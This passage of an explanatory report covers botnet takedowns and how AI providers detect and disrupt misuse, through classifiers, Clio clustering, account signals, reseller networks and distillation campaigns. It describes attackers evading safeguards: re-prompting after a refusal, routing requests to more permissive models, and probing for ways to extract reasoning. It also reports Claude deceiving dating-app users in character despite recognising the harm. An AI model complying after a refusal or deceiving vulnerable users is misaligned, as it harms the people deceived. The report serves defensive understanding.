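The proxy market adjusted quickly to the IPIDEA takedown. *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (Krebs, 2026) cites the founder of Synthient, a company that tracks proxies, who said that a rival called NetNut became much more popular afterward. In July the FBI, Google and others acted against NetNut, which had at least two million devices. IPIDEA itself had bought capacity from competitors and resold it. Google (2026) concluded that a lasting disruption would have to target several connected providers, because they constantly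 resell one another's networks.

The next operation went further up the supply chain. In autumn 2026 Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) accuses the manufacturer, Videostrong, of building malware into the boxes and selling criminals access to them. Those criminals also spread their malware in other ways. Google disrupted their control domains too, and expects this to cut them off from at least 10 million more devices.

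Google also banned Videostrong from making certified Android devices, using its control of the platform as it had with Gmail's rules for bulk senders. But the certification tests had missed the malware, which loaded only after a box's first start-up. Many cheap boxes run unofficial versions of Android and never go through certification.

It is too early to know how long the NetNut and XCPE disruptions will last. Google's figures measure how many devices the proxy networks lost, not how many attacks failed as a result. An attacker who needs 100,000 addresses may be barely affected when a network shrinks from ten million addresses to five million.

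### What makes a disruption last

Arrests alone have a poor record. According to Glasgow City of Science and Innovation's summary of the 2019 booter research, arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks, and sentences in one country did not affect attackers in another. The Rustock botnet disappeared without any publicly known arrest.

Fear of exposure may matter more than arrests. In autumn 2025 someone published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. Trend Micro then saw a marked decline in Lumma's activity, whereas the seizure of 2,300 domains had produced only a slight dip. But many customers moved to two rival services, and Lumma's activity began to rise again in the week of 20 October.

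Takedowns work best against chokepoints, services that many attackers depend on and can't easily replace. Booters soon replaced their seized domains, since a new one costs only a few dollars. HackForums was a chokepoint because booters found their customers there. Its owner closed the booter market after a phone call with an FBI agent, and attacks stayed down for 13 weeks, longer than after any of the domain seizures. PayPal was another chokepoint. When it closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the PayPal customers of vDOS, a large booter, switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Even so, vDOS probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators.

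Skilled labour can also be a chokepoint. In their slides for *Booting the booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues recommended targeting the people who manage booters' servers, because the work takes some technical skill but is tedious and low-status. AI agents can now do much of this kind of work, so losing a server manager may soon matter less to a booter. AI agents can't as easily replace customers who have stopped trusting a service. The booters that returned in 2022 had far more trouble with customers than with software.

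The evidence on continuous pressure is mixed. The FBI's second wave of booter seizures came less than five months after the first and had no clear effect on attacks, although it was also much smaller. A cheaper campaign did better. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on the UK had been growing but stopped growing while the adverts ran. Attacks on the US, where the adverts didn't appear, grew faster than before. The vDOS sentencing took place in Britain just as the campaign began, but its measured effect lasted only three weeks. Attacks on the UK started to rise again in August, about two months after the adverts ended.

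## How AI model providers detect misuse of their services

Spam filters, fraud models and botnet takedowns usually act on abuse that has already begun. A model provider can sometimes see abuse while the attacker is still preparing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, compares what Anthropic and a social media site can see of an influence campaign. The site usually sees the campaign once its posts are circulating, whereas Anthropic may see people choosing targets and drafting the posts. Anthropic cannot see the campaign after it goes live, so it relies on public reporting and other companies' data to learn what happened.

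Model providers also get very few complaints from victims. People can report a scam email to their mailbox provider or a stolen card to their bank, but someone deceived by a chatbot usually doesn't know which company's model wrote the messages. In the earlier formula for expected reports, *s × N × p*, the reporting rate *p* is therefore close to zero for a model provider, however large its share of the traffic. Providers have to find most abuse by examining their own customers' activity.

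### From a suspicious request to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides the work into six steps: detect suspicious activity, investigate it, work out who is responsible, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards, and share the findings. Leads come from automated tools, the company's enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources.

The most basic automated tool is a classifier that checks one exchange at a time. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application for work to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but the work was due to take place at a military research institute, so Anthropic's staff kept investigating. They found that behind the request was a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic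 doesn't offer Claude.

Some requests are too ambiguous for a classifier. In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, which could lead to painkillers or weapons. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned the researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, which it could do without knowing how they intended to use the toxins.

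Account signals include where customers connect from, how they pay and whether they share a network address with someone already banned. One account used to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, had a randomly generated email address and logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. It turned out to be a reseller's account with more than a dozen unrelated customers. When these signals look suspicious, Anthropic can require users to verify their identity.

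Providers also run probes on a model's internal activity. Anthropic expanded its probes in 2026 to look for behaviour common among the most dangerous hackers among its users, but it gave no figures for how many real cases the probes catch or how often they flag innocent users.

Automated tools can't find all misuse. Of the nine influence operations described in its report, Anthropic says its internal detections found two, its investigations found five, and outside tips led it to the other two. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, pointed Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI warned it about suspicious activity in Kenya by someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after an earlier ban.

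### Clio

Staff can't read millions of conversations a day, and many customers would object if they tried. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations without people reading each one.

Clio works in four steps. First, a language model summarises each conversation by answering a set question, such as what the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Second, software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into *k* groups by assigning each one to the nearest of *k* central points, moving each point to the average position of its group, and repeating until the groups stop changing. Third, a language model reads samples from each group and writes a title and description for the group. Fourth, Clio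 arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to a specific kind of writing.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, ten million would cost about $5,000, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

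When Anthropic uses Clio to study ordinary use, it discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few. Another model then removes descriptions that still contain private information. When Anthropic looks for abuse, it turns off both protections and lets a small number of authorised staff trace a group back to individual accounts. Clio therefore offers much less privacy in safety investigations, where investigators may need to see a group of only five suspicious accounts.

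Tamkin and colleagues give several examples of abuse that Clio revealed. In one, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam. Another set of accounts used the same complex prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Some of these groups varied their wording enough to evade a search for repeated text, but Clio matched their messages by meaning.

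Anthropic doesn't ban accounts solely because Clio has placed them in a suspicious group, since innocent users can end up there too. Like other methods that rely on pooled data, Clio is weak against rare attacks. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for detecting a single example of extreme misuse.

Clio also gave a rare look at classifier errors. The researchers compared the classifiers' decisions with a language model's ratings of how concerning the conversations were, group by group. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often flagged people asking for help with a CV, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 60% of conversations in a group about writing extremely sexual and violent novels. These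 comparisons treat the language model's ratings as correct, so they would not reveal any mistakes it shared with the classifiers.

### A network of fake dating apps

The clearest published example of abuse that isn't visible in individual conversations is a network of more than 20 dating apps that Anthropic tracked as GTG-15001. An app studio in China built the apps with Claude's help and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real people. These personas sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly two per second.

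Users in the United States swiped through profiles that included three AI personas for every real person. Messages and matches used up a quota, and users paid for more. The studio instructed Claude never to reveal that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each user through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. The studio's own software generated fake likes and profile visitors, and recorded which users were starting to doubt that their matches were human.

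The real people were gig workers. They made video calls and followed users on social media, which helped convince users that the apps were genuine. A small model from another company offered the workers three replies to choose from. It also rated the attractiveness of faces and moderated photos and voice recordings, while a separate image-editing model produced profile pictures. The providers of those models would have had even less evidence of romance fraud than Anthropic did.

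Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, where an AI character might also refuse to admit that it is an AI. But users of a companion app know they are talking to an AI, whereas the studio deceived its users through advertising that never appeared in the conversations. In a few cases, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but kept replying in character.

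The table compares what one exchange could show with what Anthropic could learn by connecting the studio's accounts.

| Evidence | In one exchange | Across accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Character | A flirtatious persona | More than 4,700 personas run by one business |
| Conversation | A developing romance | The same stages repeated with thousands of people |
| Customer | A small organisation | Many throwaway organisations, plus accounts held by the studio's employees |
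| Connection | An American network address | Traffic from the operation passing through the same proxy |
| Product | A companion app | More than 20 dating apps with similar code |

Anthropic doesn't say which of these signals it noticed first. The studio had bought access through Chinese resellers, and Anthropic says its general enforcement against account abuse often catches resellers' accounts. Anthropic may therefore have found the studio because it used resellers, and only afterwards discovered what the conversations were for.

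The studio also hid from Apple and Google, which could inspect its apps but not its conversations with Claude. It gave parts of the code different names in each app to defeat checks for similar apps, and the apps showed a special interface while app-store staff reviewed them. Anthropic passed these details to both companies.

### Patterns of behaviour

OpenAI says it looks at patterns of behaviour more than isolated exchanges, so that it can stop abuse without disrupting ordinary users. In one group of Korean-language accounts, for example, each account was used for a separate task, such as converting a browser extension or setting up a private network on a server, and many were active during the same narrow periods. Any one account could have belonged to a freelance programmer, but together they looked like the work of a team developing malware. Their activity also overlapped with activity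 described in a security company's report on attacks against diplomatic missions in South Korea.

Some of the connecting evidence comes from outside the provider's service. In another case, someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. A provider with its own records of hacking groups has more chances to make such a match. Google was already tracking more than 550 groups that used the IPIDEA proxy network, so it should be able to look for signs of known groups among users of its AI models as well as investigate suspicious prompts.

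The idea of judging a sequence of requests predates ChatGPT. Researchers worried that attackers would send an image-recognition service thousands of slightly altered pictures until it misidentified one. A single picture may look normal, so some researchers proposed storing each customer's recent queries and flagging long runs of near-copies. Brown and colleagues' monitor for AI services extends this approach to attacks spread across many accounts.

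Much of the most revealing evidence in the published cases comes from attackers' office work. The Date Bait scammers asked ChatGPT to prepare reports on their victims. Iranian propagandists who used VPNs to hide named their employers and job titles in conversations with Claude. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence operation that asked ChatGPT to polish its work reports, and those reports revealed the precautions it took to avoid discovery.

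In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian campaign in Latin America that the company called Dark Clark. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material. OpenAI learned about the campaign largely because the operators used ChatGPT for these reports. It was the most far-reaching influence operation OpenAI had disrupted, and the first it had placed in Category 5 for reach.

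A small piece of visible activity can also lead investigators to a much larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation into AI-generated social media posts uncovered a fake think tank, a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. But such discoveries depend on attackers being careless. A more disciplined group could keep its internal reports off ChatGPT, or write them with a model on its own computers.

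### The study of 832 banned accounts

Case studies can't show which kinds of abuse are common. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tried to find this out for hacking. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity, leaving out banned accounts without enough detail about what the user had done.

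The researchers wrote a summary of each account's activity, identified the attack techniques in it, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking methods. The catalogue divides attacks into tactics, which are goals such as stealing data, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those goals. They recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 main tactics.

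| Activity | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding security defences by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare tools. Far fewer, 54 accounts, used it to move between machines in a network they had already entered. Their risk scores averaged 56.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues calculated each score by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. Part of the gap may come from this method, because someone already inside a victim's network is likely to get more points for harm.

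The number of techniques an attacker used correlated only weakly with risk (0.27). The highest-scoring attacker, a group that ran an espionage campaign in 2025, used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had connected Claude to hacking tools and let it carry out many stages of the attack without asking a person. A monitor that counts suspicious requests could miss this difference, so Anthropic is developing signals to detect long chains of autonomous actions.

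The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers were using AI for more dangerous work, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic became better at finding dangerous attackers, those attackers would make up a larger share of the banned accounts even if their share of all attackers stayed the same.

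The 67.3% figure for malware has a similar problem, because someone who asks for help with malware is probably easier to catch than someone who asks for help sorting a list of stolen files. Suppose Anthropic catches half of the attackers who develop malware but only a tenth of the others. The 560 malware developers in the study would then represent 1,120 attackers and the other 272 accounts would represent 2,720, so only 29% of all attackers would be developing malware. The study describes the attackers that Anthropic caught and understood, who may be quite different from those it missed.

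### What the published cases can't show

Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them because they were notable and novel. That is a sensible way to warn other defenders about new methods, but a poor way to measure how well detection works, because the report includes only cases Anthropic eventually found. The report doesn't estimate how many cases Anthropic missed or how many innocent customers its systems flagged.

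Anthropic discloses some failures. In one Chinese surveillance operation, Claude refused a request and then complied after further prompting. In a related operation, it helped across many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic also reports searching 30 days of activity linked to certain foreign state institutions and finding about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. This gives some idea of how many legitimate users a broad search can pick up, but it isn't a false positive rate.

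Providers could use outside tips to estimate how much they miss. Suppose a provider finds *A* operations itself, outsiders independently find *B*, and *C* appear on both lists. A standard method for estimating animal populations gives the total as roughly

*A × B / C*

If the provider found 40 operations, outsiders found 10, and four were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, and the provider would have found 40% of them. The true total would probably be higher, because careless operations are easier for everyone to find. Anthropic's report describes two cases that came from tips but omits how many other tips concerned operations the company already knew about, so readers can't make this calculation.

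Providers could also hire testers to attempt realistic abuse from ordinary accounts, then count how many attempts go undetected. This would cover only the methods the testers thought of, but it would give a miss rate, which the case studies can't.

The published cases offer some evidence that safeguards change attackers' behaviour. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals used only Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked the work. The Chinese AI company Zhipu, trying to copy Claude's hacking abilities through distillation, gave up on Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's, where it thought the safeguards were weaker. In both cases, the safeguards limited the help these users could get from the best models but displaced their work to other models.

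Anthropic reports no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in these cases, except in one distillation case. Strong safeguards and restricted access probably explain much of this. But Anthropic would report the same thing if the people misusing those models were better at avoiding detection, and readers can't tell from the report how often that happened.

### How long operations lasted

Few of the reports include when an operation began and when the provider noticed and stopped it. Anthropic gives enough information for a partial list.

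| Operation | Duration given or implied | What it had done |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals using a stolen API key | About three weeks | Attacked several organisations and broke into a French retail chain |
| Hacktivist using stolen keys | One month | Entered the systems of at least 14 organisations |
| Bird flu research | Several weeks | Exchanged thousands of messages with Claude |
| About 70 fake news sites | At least 11 weeks | Published at least 8,913 articles |
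| Distillation by Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Exchanged over 151 million messages with Claude |

The figure for the fake news sites is a minimum based on dates in the report. The sites published nearly identical articles on 11 September 2025, and the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards. Anthropic says it stopped this network early, before it built a real audience. The network may have had little influence by then, but it had already published thousands of articles in about 20 languages.

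Even a correct ban comes too late for some operations. A former editor at the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude in work that spread false claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. If Anthropic disrupted the operation no earlier than December, the ban came at least two months after the vote.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, has similar gaps in its dates. It says the earliest activity OpenAI observed was in the first week of July, so the campaign could have lasted up to about 12 weeks, or OpenAI could have stopped it much sooner and waited to announce it.

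A ban doesn't always end an operation. The platform that served the chikungunya researchers regained access to Claude within days, and within weeks its developer was using new identities to keep building it. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. Anthropic now looks for the behaviour of known operators so it can recognise them when they return with new accounts.

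Hackers can do serious damage long before investigators finish linking accounts. One group went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. To stop attacks that fast, a provider has to act while the model is still working. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that detect and block requests for activities such as ransomware development and mass data theft as they happen. Anthropic also has a verification programme that lets approved security professionals keep using the models for work that could help either attackers or defenders.

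## Attackers who divide their activity and providers who share what they see

To stop a campaign, a model provider must know which requests belong to it. In the earlier email example, splitting 100,000 messages into 1,000 unconnected batches kept nearly all of them below the threshold for an investigation. People who misuse AI models get the same benefit by opening many accounts, using stolen API keys, buying access from resellers, or dividing their work among several providers.

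### Many accounts

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes how attackers open accounts automatically. One group linked to China tried to use publicly available software that registers paid accounts with AI providers, gets past the sign-up checks and immediately cancels the subscriptions. This lets attackers exploit free trials and keep working when a provider bans some of their accounts. Another group linked to China, which mainly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

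The provider still sees the text of every request, as well as the sign-ups. Each account needs an email address and often a phone number or payment card, so an attacker who opens hundreds of accounts is likely to reuse some of these details. Google's report is good evidence that attackers pool accounts. But Google doesn't say how many accounts these groups opened or how much they used them, so the report can't show how often pooling defeats detection.

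### Stolen API keys

An attacker with a stolen key takes over an established customer's identity and doesn't have to sign up. Anthropic points out that the thief can also sell the key, or run attacks that are billed to the owner and appear to come from them.

The hacktivist who used stolen keys for a month was a French speaker who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in spring 2026. They searched public software packages for keys that companies had accidentally left in them, then rotated among the working keys so that their requests blended in with the owners' own. One break-in, at a political campaign platform, yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist also built a dark web search engine where anyone could look up people affiliated with the targeted movement.

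The criminals who used one key for about three weeks were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. They took AI keys during several break-ins and used one victim's key to attack other organisations, so that victim paid for the attacks.

Suppose a company's software sends 50,000 requests a day and a thief using the company's stolen key adds 500. The total rises by 1%, which the company may not notice on its bill. If the thief splits the 500 requests evenly among keys from ten such companies, each company's total rises by only 0.1%.

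The provider has a better chance of noticing the change in content. A shop that uses an AI model to answer questions about deliveries has no reason to start probing another company's login page, and the provider can compare new requests with the shop's normal use of its key. This comparison is less useful when the key belongs to a security company or a large software business whose requests are already varied. A classifier that blocks individual dangerous requests works in either case, because it doesn't depend on who owns the key.

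Banning the whole account also cuts off the victim, so the provider can instead cancel the stolen key and warn the owner. GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's software code, helps prevent some of these thefts by alerting service providers when it finds their keys in public code.

### Reseller networks

A reseller network pools many accounts or API keys and sells access to AI models through them. Its customers include people in countries the provider doesn't serve, people looking for lower prices, and attackers. The network spreads each customer's requests over many accounts and mixes many customers' requests in each account.

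Suppose a reseller has 1,000 accounts that each send 500 requests a day, and a scammer buys 2,000 of those requests. If the reseller spreads them evenly, each account sends two of them, or 0.4% of its traffic. Banning 100 accounts barely affects the scammer, because the reseller can send the requests through the other 900.

In February 2026, Anthropic described a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Such networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and cloud companies that also sell access to Claude, so there may be no single company that sees all of a network's requests, even when they all go to one model.

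The provider can often tell that an account belongs to a reseller, because one person is unlikely to be debugging a Korean payroll system and drafting a virology grant in the same minute. The reseller account that Anthropic connected to a banned group through shared proxies had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. But the provider may still not know which of the reseller's customers sent a particular request.

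Some resellers also cheat their customers. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent the requests to another model, and installed software that stole the buyers' Anthropic credentials. The group then sold those credentials to other resellers.

### Several providers

Attackers can also divide a task so that no provider sees all of it. The dating-app studio, for example, used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for images and reply suggestions. OpenAI likewise says that attackers may use different models at different points in their work.

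Suppose every provider starts an investigation after five suspicious requests from the same project. An attacker who sends four to each of three providers makes 12 without triggering an investigation.

The platform behind the blocked chikungunya grant application divided its requests by sensitivity. After Anthropic banned the accounts involved, the developer changed the software to send biology requests to more permissive models. A test that ran before each release was designed to fail if Claude received a request it would normally reject. Anthropic would therefore see fewer alarming requests even if the research continued.

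Anthropic learned about the arrangement because Claude had written much of its code, which the developer had described as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit documents about the research. A provider that sees only an attacker's supporting work may still learn a lot from it, as OpenAI did from the scammers who had ChatGPT write their reports.

### Distillation campaigns

Distillation campaigns are a hard test of what a provider can see, because the organisations behind them have skilled engineers and can spread millions of requests over thousands of accounts. Anthropic's September report attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies. The table shows how busy each account was for four of them, calculated from the report's figures.

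| Activity, as attributed by Anthropic | Requests | Accounts | Daily requests per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its daily peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | At least 770,609 | 273 | At least 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, customer requests over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 |

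Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic has measured, with over 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026. Each request contained a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, which Alibaba used to train its Qwen models. Alibaba disguised one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts with residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

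Moonshot's requests were harder to recognise because many came from its own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded their questions to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Most of the 5,380 accounts seemed to be in Singapore and Japan. Each sent fewer than six requests a day, so it could have passed for an ordinary user. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in all.

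Other companies could obtain Claude's answers without sending the questions themselves. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect customers' exchanges with American models. A search for repetitive prompts would find little in either case, because real people had asked the questions for their own purposes. But SenseTime exposed itself by using Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs.

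### Replies from the accused

Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September report, and DeepSeek, which Anthropic also accuses of forwarding customers' requests, did not reply to an enquiry sent outside office hours (林, 2026, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*). Alibaba had no comment on an earlier accusation in June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

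In July, after US officials similarly accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models. The ministry also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. Researchers quoted in Shen's (2026) *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* pointed to the lack of evidence for the claims about that model.

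Those replies came before Anthropic's much more detailed September report, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind its figures. Its evidence for a coordinated campaign may be strong, but readers have to trust Anthropic's account of who was responsible.

An investigation by China's internet regulator could provide a rare check from the side of the companies Anthropic named, because the regulator can question staff who know where the requests went. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the regulator summoned all seven companies and began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over user data that may have reached Anthropic. As of 22 September, the regulator had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

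### Why Anthropic found the campaigns but did not stop them sooner

Volume helped Anthropic find these campaigns, but it can't have been the only signal, since each of Moonshot's accounts sent little traffic. Distillation also tends to be repetitive, because the attacker wants answers that teach a model particular skills, such as coding. In February, Anthropic said that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts had differed from normal use. It connected the accounts through network addresses and other metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies that had seen the same actors confirmed some of its findings.

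Anthropic knew about Alibaba's campaign well before it ended. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts to run nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, as Constantin reported on June 24. But in its September report, Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July.

Later traffic probably can't explain the whole difference. Even at the peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the 38 days from 24 June to the end of July would add only about 114 million. Unless the June count stopped several weeks before the letter became public, Anthropic must have missed some of the earlier traffic at first. So the company seems to have been slow to connect all of Alibaba's accounts and unable to shut out the ones it knew about.

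Alibaba could keep going because it could replace its accounts. If accounts last *L* days on average and the attacker opens *a* new ones each day, the number working at any time is about

*a × L*

To keep 3,500 accounts working, an attacker needs 350 new ones a day if each lasts ten days, and 3,500 a day if each lasts one day. An attacker with a second pool ready can also keep operating when many accounts are banned at once.

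Anthropic's approach to enforcement may also have added some delay. The company says it tries to attribute resellers' accounts to an organisation so that it can act against the whole operation, instead of banning the accounts one by one. Banning a few accounts would warn the attacker and leave the rest working. But suspected accounts can continue collecting answers while investigators look for the others.

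Attackers also searched for gaps in the safeguards. One company sent over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the attacker then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. However, so many related tests also give the provider a lot of evidence to connect.

Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning before it answers, which makes the transcripts less useful for training another model. This measure works even when Anthropic can't tell which accounts belong to a campaign.

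### Identity checks and trusted access

Anthropic can require identity checks and bans customers who fail them, which makes replacement accounts more expensive. Suppose a verified identity costs an attacker $20 and the account lasts ten days. At the peak rate of Alibaba's accounts, about 850 requests a day, the check adds less than a quarter of a cent to the cost of each request. At the rate of Moonshot's accounts, it adds about 36 cents.

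Identity checks therefore most discourage attackers who spread their requests across many accounts, who are also the hardest to detect by volume. An attacker who responds by sending more requests through fewer accounts becomes easier to notice.

The checks are much less effective against stolen keys, because the real owner has already passed them. Criminals can also steal verified identities. One group that Anthropic investigated sent victims to fake verification pages that relayed a real identity check, then took over the verified session. This gave the group access to other online services in the victims' names.

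In trusted-access programmes, like Anthropic's for security professionals, the provider checks a smaller group of users more strictly and gives those it approves abilities that it restricts for everyone else. Anthropic argues that such programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. They should lower the base rate of abuse among users with access, and the provider knows who those users are if something goes wrong.

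But attackers then have a reason to compromise approved users. Anthropic has seen groups try to get restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but none worked. Anthropic had earlier tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because fraudsters exploited those routes most often.

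### Network signals that expose resellers

Resellers need servers to pass requests on to the provider, and those servers leave traces. Google Threat Intelligence Group says providers can analyse data about account-pooling services' network infrastructure, which helps Google disrupt them. Google gives no detection rate, and publishing the exact signals would help resellers avoid detection.

Identifying one reseller can expose several attackers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If many attackers depend on the same few networks, disrupting those networks could hinder many attackers at once. However, when Google disrupted one residential proxy network, attackers quickly moved to others connected to it, and Alibaba already had a second pool of accounts.

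Pooled traffic can be legitimate. A university may send thousands of students' requests through one account to control costs and keep their names private. From network data alone, this could look much like a reseller's traffic. An identity check would help tell them apart, because the university can say who it is, while a criminal reseller would have to invent a convincing identity.

### What companies share

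Information about one attacker can be useful to several providers. Suppose an attacker uses three providers, and each has an independent 40% chance of discovering the operation. There is a 78% chance that at least one of them does:

*1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78*

If the providers share everything and can always match the attacker's accounts, each provider's chance of being able to act rises from 40% to 78%. If they can match accounts in only half the cases where another provider discovers the attacker, the chance rises to about 59%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because providers tend to catch the same careless attackers.

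The providers need details they can match, such as an email address, a payment card, a network address or an unusual prompt. They can share much of this without handing over whole conversations. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and publishes some of the domains and network addresses that attackers used.

Organisations in other fields have built more regular ways to share. FS-ISAC, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, has circulated warnings among financial companies since 1999. A bank that detects an attack can submit the malicious addresses and a description of the method, anonymously if it prefers. A colour label shows how widely recipients may share the information. A smaller bank can then block the addresses before the attacker reaches it.

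The Global Signal Exchange handles simpler information in larger quantities. Google, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation launched it in 2024 to collect signals of scams, such as fraudulent web addresses, from many companies. A domain registrar might use a signal from an advertising platform to investigate a site it otherwise had no reason to suspect.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a much smaller group, in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI models. Its small membership makes sharing sensitive details easier, but the group leaves out many companies whose models an attacker could use.

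It is hard to measure how much harm this sharing prevents. The signals exchanged are easy to count, but a signal has no effect if the recipient already knew about it or the attacker has moved on. British banks associate modest savings with their shared records, which suggests that the benefit of each record can be small. Direct tips between AI companies have had clearer results. For example, a warning from OpenAI led Anthropic to an operation in Kenya.

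AI may also make shared technical signals go out of date sooner. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and kept rebuilding it until the products missed it. A warning describing the old file would then be useless, but one about the group's methods or targets could stay useful for longer.

### Proposals for AI agents, and obstacles to sharing

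*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes that governments set up an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, modelled on the Global Signal Exchange. It would combine signals about attacks by AI agents from model providers, cloud platforms and other companies whose services the agents use. The case for a public body is that these companies hold different parts of the evidence and, by default, either don't share it widely or share it in ways that suit their commercial interests.

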